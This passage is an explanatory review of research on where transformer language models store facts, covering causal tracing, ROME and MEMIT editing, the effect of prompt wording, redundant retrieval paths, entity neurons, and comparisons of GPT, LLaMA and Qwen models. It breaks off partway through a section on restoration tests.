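# Where models store facts: do localization results transfer across architectures, modalities and training?

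## What it means to locate a fact in a model

Knowledge localization is the study of where inside a trained language model the model recalls a fact. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a language model will usually continue with "Seattle". The model learned this fact during training, which adjusted its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until the right continuation became likely. The fact must therefore be somewhere in those weights, whether in one place or thinly spread over many. Researchers look for it partly to understand how such models work, and partly because, if a fact has a specific location, an engineer might correct an outdated one by changing a few weights, without retraining the whole model.

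Researchers in this area write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). Localizing the fact means identifying the parts of the model on which its recall causally depends. The best-known answer, from 2022, locates facts in the MLP layers at early-to-middle depth in the network, at the last word of the subject's name. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, objected that the evidence for this came only from models of the GPT family. Whether the answer holds for other models depends a good deal on exactly what it claims.

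### The parts of a transformer

GPT models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The GPT models discussed here split "The Space Needle" into four tokens: "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The final one, "le", is called the last subject token.

For every token the model holds a list of numbers called a hidden state, which starts as a fixed vector for that token (its embedding) and then passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to it. Writing h(l) for the hidden state of one token after layer l:

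h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention output brings in information from other token positions. In an autoregressive model, which predicts text from left to right, attention at each position can use only that position and earlier ones, so "le" is the first position where the whole name is available. The output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron, called a "feed-forward layer" in many papers) depends only on the hidden state at its own position. The MLP multiplies that state by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the end of the prompt into a probability for every possible next token.

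Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it. The state at "le" after layer 15 is therefore the original embedding plus everything the attention and MLP layers have added at that position.

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard test, causal tracing, which is a form of activation patching. It runs the model three times on the same prompt.

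In the clean run, the experimenter feeds in "The Space Needle is in the city of" and records every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens before the first layer. Meng and colleagues set the noise at three times the natural spread of the embeddings. The model can no longer identify the subject, so the probability of the right answer falls sharply. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reported that it fell from 0.923 to 0.001 for this prompt.

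The restored run starts from the same noisy input, but the experimenter overwrites one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual. If it answers "Seattle" again, that single state carried enough information to restore the answer. Repeating this for every token at every layer gives a map of the states that matter.

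The size of the rescue is the indirect effect. With P for the probability of the correct object:

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The damage available to repair is the total effect, P(clean) − P(corrupted), and dividing one by the other gives the normalized form:

normalized indirect effect = [P(restored) − P(corrupted)] / [P(clean) − P(corrupted)]

A value of 0 means restoring the state did not change the prediction, and a value of 1 means it repaired the prediction completely. The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of the indirect effect over many facts.

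Normalizing the indirect effect helps when comparing models that differ in confidence, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose model A gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run, and 0.45 after the experimenter restores the state at "le" in some middle layer. The indirect effect is 0.35, and the normalized effect is 0.35/0.70, or 0.5. If a less confident model B gives 0.30, 0.05 and 0.175, its indirect effect is 0.125 and its normalized effect is 0.125/0.25, also 0.5. The site looks almost three times as important in A by the raw effect, but restoring the state recovers half of the lost probability in both models.

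The map also depends on how many layers are restored at once. Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together and assigned the result to the middle of that window. This makes the effect visible but locates it less precisely, especially in shallow networks, because ten layers are about a fifth of a 48-layer model but well over half of a 16-layer one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also found that a sliding window produces a more pronounced peak than adding up the layers' individual effects.

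The other choice is how to do the damage. Instead of adding noise, an experimenter can swap in a different subject of the same kind, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, preferred the swap because noise may push a model into states that no ordinary text would produce. Zhang and Nanda tested both on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, and the clear MLP peak near layer 16 under noise hardly stood out under swapping. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times higher. Zhang and Nanda found that swapping gave the sharper result in some arithmetic tasks, and they did not conclude that the noise result is an illusion. But comparing a model traced with noise to one traced with swaps mixes differences between the models with differences between the methods.

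### What tracing showed in GPT models

Meng and colleagues ran their main experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, using 1,000 factual statements that it completed correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to about 8.5%. They reported this drop, which they call the average total effect, as 18.6 percentage points.

Two regions stood out. The late site is at the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers. It was expected, because the model's answer is computed from that position, and restoring the very last state there restores the answer by construction. The early site, at the last subject token, was the new finding. Restoring a single hidden state there had an AIE that peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, about a third of the way up the network. That peak is nearly half of the total effect.

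They then restored the MLP and attention outputs separately, in windows of ten layers. At the early site, restoring MLP outputs gave an AIE of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more, and its effect was strongest in the window centred on layer 32.

Severing is a further test of whether a restored state works through the MLP layers above it. The experimenter restores a hidden state at the last subject token as before, but holds the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values so that the clean information cannot pass through them. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing attention instead did not produce this difference between layers. The natural reading is that something in the middle MLP layers turns a representation of the name into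 information about the thing named, and that this conversion is complete above those layers.

From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers take an encoding of the subject and output memorized properties of it. These properties accumulate in the hidden state until attention in the upper layers copies them to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well. If so, the depth range is a real finding, but where the effect peaks within that range is nearly accidental.

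They repeated the tracing on GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters, 44 layers). The early site appeared in every model, but it peaked at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers at the last subject token had a more visible effect than in GPT-2, and they allowed that attention weights might play a larger part in storing facts in those models. Not every fact followed the pattern. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi", with "Electric" contributing little. When they picked the best MLP window separately for each statement, the probability of the right answer averaged 23.6%, against 15.0% for the best fixed location, so the average map evidently hides differences between individual facts.

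### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows which states can restore an answer, but not how the information travels from "le" to the end of the sentence. To study this, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used knockouts, which block one path or one module at a time and leave the input undamaged. They tested GPT-J and the 48-layer version of GPT-2, each on about 1,200 queries that the model answered correctly, and arrived at a three-step account.

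The first step is subject enrichment. Geva and colleagues took the hidden state at the last subject token and decoded it as if it were the model's final output, which yields a ranked list of words. For "Iron Man", the list in the upper layers of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They checked the top 50 words for each subject against Wikipedia passages about it, and the share of related words rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Cancelling ten consecutive early MLP layers cut that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers cut it by less than 30%. The MLP layers therefore do most of the enriching, as the tracing result suggests, though the important ones begin lower in the network than the tracing peak.

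Next, information about the relation passes to the last position in the prompt. When Geva and colleagues stopped that position from attending to the words outside the subject, such as "is in the city of", the probability of the answer fell by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to these words had its largest effect in lower layers than blocking attention to the subject did. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

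In the last step, attribute extraction, attention layers in the upper part of the network extract the requested property from the enriched subject state. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in these layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. When layer outputs at the last position were decoded into words, the final answer ranked first in at least one attention layer for 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so attention does more than copy the top-ranked word to the last position.

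In Meng and colleagues' account, the MLP layers store the fact and attention copies it. Geva and colleagues examined the weights of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose own weights link the subject to the attribute. Their results suggest that attention also stores some of the knowledge. They acknowledge that their method of decoding hidden states and weights into words is only approximate, so the percentages deserve less trust than the ordering of the steps.

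Later work has complicated the three steps without discarding them. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still presents a canonical picture built largely on these two papers. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identified attention heads that read only the relation and promote answers of the right type regardless of the subject, so the final answer is partly a sum of independent contributions. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found two parallel routes in four models for recalling facts that change over time. One runs through the last subject token, and the other runs directly from the date to the end of the prompt.

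### Rewriting a fact: ROME and MEMIT

If the middle MLP layers hold facts, it should be possible to change a fact by changing their weights. Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) partly to test their own hypothesis. Methods like ROME, which choose a site through localization and then rewrite its weights, are called locate-then-edit methods.

ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory of keys and values. A key k is the vector that enters the matrix, and stands for the subject. A value v is the vector that comes out, and stands for what the model retrieves about that subject. Over all the pairs that the matrix already stores, Wk is approximately v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a new pair:

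- The key k′ is the vector that enters W at the last subject token, averaged over a set of short random texts that end in "Space Needle".
- The value v′ comes from an optimization: a search for the MLP output that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for altering its general idea of what the Space Needle is.

The edited matrix W′ must satisfy W′k′ = v′ exactly, while disturbing the existing pairs as little as possible in the least-squares sense. That problem has a closed solution:

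W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, where Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk′)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the layer's current output for the Space Needle and the output it should return. The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, summarizes which keys are common in ordinary text and reduces the edit's effect on them. Multiplying W′ by k′ cancels the denominator and leaves Wk′ + (v′ − Wk′), which equals the target v′. The change is called "rank-one" because it is a single column vector times a single row vector.

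The method worked well on 7,500 counterfactual edits to GPT-2 XL. The new object became more probable than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of tests with rephrased prompts. The model favored the correct answer for similar subjects in 75.4% of tests, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Edits generalized best at layer 18 and at the last subject token, close to the traced site, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation of the tracing result.

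ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts at once with MEMIT, which spreads the change over a range of MLP layers. They chose the range by tracing with severed MLP layers. In GPT-J, it runs from layer 3 to layer 8, after which severing makes little difference. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, the main mathematical difference is that ROME imposes the new fact as an exact constraint, while MEMIT minimizes a squared error over old and new facts together. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT produced the right answer for 96.7% of the edited prompts, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied one fact after another.

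### Importance during recall and storage in weights

These results do not quite establish that facts are stored at the early site. Causal tracing acts on hidden states, which exist only while the model processes a prompt, and not on weights. The state at "le" after layer 15 is the running total of contributions from every layer up to that point. Restoring it restores all of those contributions together, so the result cannot show which of them supplied the fact. Severing narrows the location to a type of module, but it also acts on outputs computed for particular prompts.

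Restoring a state also tests only whether that state is sufficient to bring the answer back. Testing whether a component is necessary requires damaging it alone in an otherwise clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives an example with the phrase "Nobel Peace", where an attention head carries information about "Nobel" to a neuron that also receives "Peace". Restoring components one at a time identifies only the neuron. Damaging them one at a time identifies the neuron, the head and the word embeddings, because the circuit fails if any one of them is damaged. A component can be necessary without storing the fact, as with the attention head here, which only moves information.

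Even when a test shows that one pathway is sufficient, other pathways may be equally sufficient. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this point in general terms, and *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports several equivalent sets of layers for recalling the same attribute within one model.

Successful editing is weaker evidence of where a fact is stored than it might seem, even though ROME changes the weights themselves. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness, rather than single facts, in a model with 1,024 attention heads. They optimized an intervention on 16 heads that an established method had identified as the location of truthfulness, and it worked about as well as training the whole model for the purpose. Interventions on 16 randomly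 chosen heads often worked just as well. When they tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own. An edit can evidently override a behaviour from a place that had no special role in producing it. Hase and colleagues similarly found that, for facts, the layers that tracing ranks highest are not reliably the best ones to edit. Edits and traces are both informative, but neither is enough to establish where a model stores a fact.

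### What could transfer to another model

The GPT result is therefore several claims bundled together, and each could hold or fail separately in a new model.

| Level | The claim for GPT-2 XL | What transfer would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Token position | The early site lies at the last subject token | The same position matters in the new model |
| Depth range | The peak lies about a third of the way up | The peak lies at a similar fraction of the depth |
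| Module type | MLP outputs outweigh attention outputs at the early site | The same type of module dominates there |
| Individual component | Layer 15 has the highest effect | The layer or head with the same number has the same role |
| Best editing site | ROME generalizes best at layer 18 | Edits work best at the corresponding place |
| Method | Tracing separates an early site from a late one | The procedure still gives a readable answer |

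Some of these claims would be much more surprising than others if they held in other models. In any left-to-right model, the complete name is first available at the last subject token, so finding an early site there in another such model is only modest evidence of a shared mechanism. Finding that MLP layers dominate in another model would be stronger evidence, because the transformer equation simply adds attention and MLP outputs together and doesn't require either to dominate.

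There is little reason to expect individual components to occupy the same position in different models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that the numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, even for two models with the same design and training data. Trott compared nine training runs, differing only in their random starting point, for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. Heads that attend to the previous token emerged at nearly the same stage of training in all of them, after roughly two billion tokens, but the positions of these heads varied considerably more. If position varies even between nearly identical models, a shift of a few layers between GPT-2 XL and an unrelated model hardly counts as a failure of transfer.

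The method can fail in ways that look like findings about the model. Meng and colleagues noticed that with weaker noise, the corrupted run stayed so close to the clean one that there was little damage to repair, and the indirect effects were hard to see. The right amount of noise depends on the scale of a model's embeddings, and they had to reset it for GPT-J and again for GPT-NeoX. If a new model shows no clear peak in indirect effects, its recall may be spread out, or the noise may have been too weak.

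## How much the located site varies within one model

Rewording a question can move the peak of a trace in GPT-2 XL by five layers, so if a trace peaks at layer 15 in GPT-2 XL and at the equivalent of layer 20 in another model, the two models don't necessarily recall facts differently. Comparing models requires measuring how far the site moves within one model when only the wording, the kind of knowledge or the method changes.

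### Rewording the question

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, built a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts and tried it on GPT-2 XL. The trace peaked at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The model answered "Paris" each time, so the peaks for a single fact spanned eight layers, a sixth of the network. Three wordings of the Space Needle fact gave peaks at layers 18, 14 and 14.

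These examples cover only six prompts about two facts. Benz and colleagues mention that other facts behaved similarly, but also that the peaks tended to fall in the same general region and that the variation needs a proper study. The examples are a good reason to distrust the exact layer number from a single trace, but they don't show much more than that.

Hase and colleagues traced a larger sample of 652 facts, one by one, in GPT-J. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the range of layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, some at the very bottom of the network and others at layers 16 to 20. Most peaks were also broad. Only 74 facts had a concentrated effect, meaning that at most three other layers reached half the height of the peak. When a dozen layers have similar effects, a small disturbance can change which layer has the largest one.

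The location of the peak also depends on the size of the restoration window. In GPT-J, a ten-layer window labelled "layer 5" restores layers 1 to 10, but the window labelled "layer 1" is cut off at the start of the network and restores only layers 1 to 5. The layer 5 result therefore reflects twice as many restored layers, and peaks cluster there. When Hase and colleagues used smaller windows on the same model, these peaks shifted outwards towards the first and last layers.

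Average traces are still useful. Averaging over a thousand facts cancels much of the scatter between them, so two averages can differ reliably even when the gap is smaller than the spread of individual traces. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every prompt, such as one caused by the window size or a recurring sentence pattern.

At the level of individual neurons, the single units that make up an MLP layer, the effect of wording is much stronger. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, took several wordings of each fact and used three existing methods to find the neurons most responsible for the answer to each wording. They then calculated a consistency score:

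consistency = neurons found for at least two wordings / neurons found for any wording

A fact counted as inconsistent if its score fell below a cut-off. With a fixed cut-off, 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B were inconsistent under all three methods. The percentages depend on the cut-off, and a second way of setting it gave 53%, 70% and 70%. Even the "consistent" facts had average scores of only 0.14 to 0.30, so most of the neurons located for them appeared for just one wording of the fact.

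To check that the methods were not picking neurons at random, Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons they had found for one wording of a question. In LLaMA3-8B this erased the answer to that wording about as well for inconsistent facts (a success score of 0.34) as for consistent ones (0.28). When they asked the question in other words, the score was 0.04 for inconsistent facts and 0.30 for consistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised the score for inconsistent facts from 0.04 to 0.40, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. They concluded that such neurons belong to a query rather than to a fact, and that attention selects which ones to use. Two wordings could still rely on different neurons in the same layers, so this result is compatible with a fairly stable depth range.

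### Changing the kind of knowledge

Most tracing studies use facts that link a named thing to a single word, such as a city or a language. Rules are a useful contrast, because the same rule can appear as a formula, as a description in words, or as a worked instance with numbers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, traced 200 rules from mathematics and physics in all three forms, repeating them to make 1,000 prompts per form. They used four models, two of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. The strongest effects were at the last subject token throughout, but the layers differed:

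| Model | Formulas and descriptions | Worked instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | layers 2–4 | layers 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | about layers 3–5 | about layers 12–14 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | about layers 7–9 | about layers 15–16 |

Within each model, the peak is about seven to eleven layers later for a worked instance than for a formula. For the same form, the peak differs between models by at most five layers. Comparing formulas in GPT-J with worked instances in LLaMA-3-8B would therefore show a large difference that came mostly from the prompts. It's less clear that the two forms are stored in different places, because a worked instance requires a calculation and its later peak may reflect the arithmetic.

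The type of module that matters may also depend on whether a prompt asks about an instance of a concept or the concept's definition. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of prompt in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. When the prompt asked what a particular publisher, such as Victoria University Press, is a type of, the results followed the familiar pattern of MLP layers at the early site and attention at the late site. When it asked for the definition of "publisher", attention mattered at the early site alongside the MLP layers. The main analysis covers only this concept, so it can only suggest that attention plays a larger part in recalling definitions. It does mean that a strong attention effect at the early site isn't enough to show that a model differs from GPT.

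Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on 1,207 statements of ordinary facts, adding noise to the words expressing the relation rather than to the subject. The important sites moved to higher MLP layers and to attention layers in the middle and upper part of the network. The researchers took this as evidence that models store relations separately from entities, and partly in attention.

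However, some of that shift follows from the experiment's design. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise on "is in the city of" leaves the states at "Needle" untouched, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Restoring an undamaged state has no effect, so the early site at the subject must disappear from the map whatever the model does there. The design explains the editing results of Wei and colleagues less easily. When they used ROME in GPT-2 XL to edit facts through the relation, the edit succeeded in 99.99% of tests of the relation but only 27.92% of tests of the entity. Edits through the entity carried over to the relation in 96.12% of tests, though less well with rephrased prompts. The two kinds of edit evidently don't change the same association, even though they target the same triple.

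Memorized phrases differ from facts at the late site, where the relevant information reaches the last token. In a small, informal set of about 40 prompts for GPT-2 XL, this happened at roughly layers 7 to 13 for strings such as ".co.uk", layers 15 to 22 for stock phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", and layers 25 to 35 for facts such as the capital of Wales. The phrases were also easier for the model than the facts, which could account for some of the gap.

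Some knowledge may have no stable site. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that when prompts asked for the current year directly, no layer or token position was consistently important across four types of prompt. In an associative version of the task, some locations were consistently important.

### Several routes to one answer

All of these comparisons change the prompt. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked whether one model can compute the same answer to the same prompt in more than one place. They looked for an "attribute-computation path", a set of layers that is enough for the model to answer correctly when applied in order to the hidden states of the entity's name. A path is minimal if the model needs every layer in it.

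The example prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The first operation, lock, takes the state of "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copies it into all later layers, so they can't develop it further. If the model still answers "German", the name needed no processing beyond that layer. The earliest layer where this happens is layer 9.

The second operation, isolate, tests which of the layers below that point are necessary. It uses a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which has a different answer. The experimenter sends Merkel's state only through chosen layers, passing each one's output directly to the next chosen layer, and fills the layers in between with states from the Gates prompt. If the model still answers "German", it did not need to process Merkel's name in the skipped layers.

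The search starts from Merkel's embedding and makes the longest jump that works. Feeding the embedding straight into layer 5 fails because the model answers "English", but feeding it into layer 4 works. From the output of layer 4, the longest jump that works is to layer 8, and the search continues this way until the state is good enough to lock. This search is "greedy" because it takes the longest jump at each step without checking whether a shorter one would lead to a better path overall.

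Hochman and colleagues reran the search without the upper limit at the first sufficient layer to find an alternative path. Removing the limit allows long jumps into much later layers. They tested 2,000 prompts in each of two models. This table gives average lengths and end points, and the lengths count the embedding as one step.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
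| Primary path: length | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary path: last layer needed | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Alternative path: length | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Alternative path: last layer needed | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The paper's title describes retrieval as non-contiguous, which fits Qwen3 better than LLaMA. LLaMA's primary paths skip 0.7 layers on average, and two thirds of them skip none, while Qwen3's skip an average of 2.0. The evidence for redundancy is more similar across the two models. Most facts had a second path in both, and for about a third of the prompts, joining the early part of one path to the later part of the other path still gave the right answer.

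The final state on a path is often not enough. When Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers only that state and took everything before it from the other prompt, LLaMA failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen3 in 56.05%. In those cases the model must also have used the entity's earlier states when processing later words. A method that looks for a single layer where a fact becomes available will miss this dependence on earlier states.

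For the same facts in the same model, the alternative path ends nine or ten layers later than the primary one, while the primary paths of the two models end little more than three layers apart. One weakness of this comparison is that the alternative paths appear only when an experimenter forces the model away from its usual route. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model uses them in a normal run. The layer where a path ends also depends on the method. When they filled the skipped layers with the path's own latest state instead of the other entity's states, the alternative paths in LLaMA ended at layer 17.73 on average rather than 13.93. Path lengths hardly changed, so the amount of processing seems more reliable to compare than its location.

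### Editing away from the traced site

Meng and colleagues had compared edits with traces only on average, over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact. For each of their 652 facts in GPT-J, they measured the tracing effect of the MLP layers, restoring five at a time, and then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in probability it achieved:

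rewrite score = [P(false answer after edit) − P(false answer before)] / [1 − P(false answer before)]

At layer 6, where GPT-J is usually edited, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13, so facts with a stronger effect there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

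These figures are less dramatic than they look, because ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. That left few failures for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% presumably reflects the poor results at that layer. But the conclusion holds on measures where this is less of a problem. For rephrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, and tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points. Restricting the analysis to the 74 facts with concentrated effects didn't make tracing more predictive, and neither did erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them.

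The connection was closest in a task that Hase and colleagues designed to resemble tracing, in which they edited the model to give the correct answer despite noise on the subject. Even there, tracing added at most 3.2 points. They concluded that tracing shows where a model carries information while it processes a prompt, which is a different question from where best to intervene. They still saw some value in tracing because, on average, it had correctly picked out the last subject token as the position to edit.

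Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit can work in a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be stored because it can override whatever other layers have contributed. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They found this puzzling, because later layers depend on getting the right kind of input from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it. An example from Benz and colleagues fits the idea of overriding. In the unedited GPT-2 XL, "South", for South Africa, became the leading candidate for Elon Musk's birthplace only at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was leading by layer 24. The edit seems to have inserted a new answer before the usual process produced one, though this is one fact in one model.

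Hochman and colleagues proposed another explanation. If the model must transform a name several times before it can answer, an edit can succeed by changing any one of those transformations, whether or not the fact is stored there. This explains successful edits in early layers well, but it is less convincing for the successful edits at layers 17 to 25 of GPT-J. In the two models they studied, the necessary processing of the name usually ends well before that depth. If GPT-J is similar, overriding is the better explanation. Their experiments changed hidden states rather than weights, so they did not test the proposal directly.

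Tracing apparently did help in one case. After tracing their rules, Wang, Zhao and colleagues adapted MEMIT to edit the early layers for formulas and descriptions and the middle layers for worked instances. Across the four models, their method scored on average 50.19 percentage points higher than the best competing method on whether an edited rule held in all its forms. This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing predicts the best layer for an individual fact, whereas here it guided the choice of layers for a whole class of prompts. Some of the gain may also come from making two coordinated edits, which one could check by making the same two edits in layers that tracing did not favour.

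### Neurons for single entities

The evidence on wording and on paths suggests that recall is spread out and flexible, but Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found much more local recall in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They searched language models for "entity cells", MLP neurons that are each tied to a single entity. These are the equivalent of the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

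To find the cell for Donald Trump, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. After adjusting each neuron for its normal level of activity, they ranked them all by:

stability = (mean activation)² / standard deviation of activation

A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly and consistently to an entity's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of 200 well-known entities. The formula favours consistent neurons by design, so the consistency of the top neurons proves little, but nothing in the formula favours early layers.

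The causal tests are more persuasive. When Yona and colleagues multiplied the activity of the top neuron for Barack Obama by −3, the model's normalized score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

They also tried the reverse. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the state at "X" to the average for all entities, and switched on one entity's cell. A correct answer appeared among the model's top five candidates for 63.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% when they switched on the wrong cell or none. The test used 109 questions that the model could already answer with the name present, and Yona and colleagues chose the best activation strength separately for each entity, so the result is somewhat inflated.

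A single decisive neuron can be consistent with facts being spread across many layers and alternative paths. Yona and colleagues interpret such neurons as access points that identify an entity, while other parts of the model supply the facts about it. Suppressing the Obama neuron would then disrupt many facts about him at once, even if those facts are widely distributed. This interpretation would also explain why the neuron stays the same under changes in the input that strongly affect the neurons found by Chen and colleagues, who were looking for individual facts. For each entity, the same neuron responded to different forms of the name: most misspellings of "Barack Obama", both "FBI" and its full name, and "Paris" in several scripts.

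The cells may not always represent an entity's identity. In the full list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The method reads each name at its last token, so these cells may be responding to the final word.

The results were also much weaker outside Qwen2.5. Yona and colleagues found early-layer candidates in all seven models, but the layers were generally deeper and more varied in the four models from other families. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 40 of the 200 cells passed the suppression test, and switching on the cell restored knowledge for 5 of those 40. OLMo-7B did better, with 23 out of 37. Because the search ranks neurons one at a time, it could easily miss an entity that a model represents with several neurons, so a low count does not show that the model lacks an early site for recognizing entities.

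## GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models compared

Yona and colleagues looked for one kind of neuron in seven models. Choe and colleagues asked more broadly whether recalling a fact depends mainly on MLP layers, as in GPT, or on attention layers. They tested 17 models with between 12 and 48 layers. Five belong to the GPT family (four sizes of GPT-2, plus GPT-J), three to Meta's LLaMA family and five to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The other four are DeepSeek models, but the Chinese company made them by further training existing Qwen and LLaMA models, so the comparison covers only three families of design.

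Their main conclusion is that Qwen models recall facts more through attention in the earliest layers than through MLP layers. If so, the most informative part of the GPT result, the dominance of MLP layers at the early site, doesn't transfer even to another left-to-right transformer. The experiments give good reason to think that early attention matters in Qwen, but it is much less certain that it matters more than the MLP layers, because the three tests gave conflicting results.

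The prompts come from COUNTERFACT, a set of factual statements that Meng and colleagues compiled to evaluate ROME. Choe and colleagues used 100 statements with correctly predicted answers, while the original tracing used 1,000, so the random error in an average is roughly three times as large. They set the noise at three standard deviations of the subject embeddings and compared the modules at the last subject token. They do not state how many neighbouring layers they restored at once, but their code builds on that of Meng and colleagues, who restored ten. A ten-layer window is very wide for LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers.

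### Restoration

The restoration test applies ordinary causal tracing separately to attention outputs and MLP outputs. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the early MLP layers had high indirect effects, as expected. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the early attention layers had notably high indirect effects.

High attention effects do not imply low MLP effects. Choe and colleagues report that in the other four sizes of Qwen2.5, both modules contribute in the early layers at the last subject token. In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts and found both effects, with attention effects peaking in about the first five layers and MLP effects in the middle layers.

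Differences in confidence between the models matter less here because the comparison is between two modules in the same model, with the same prompts and noise.

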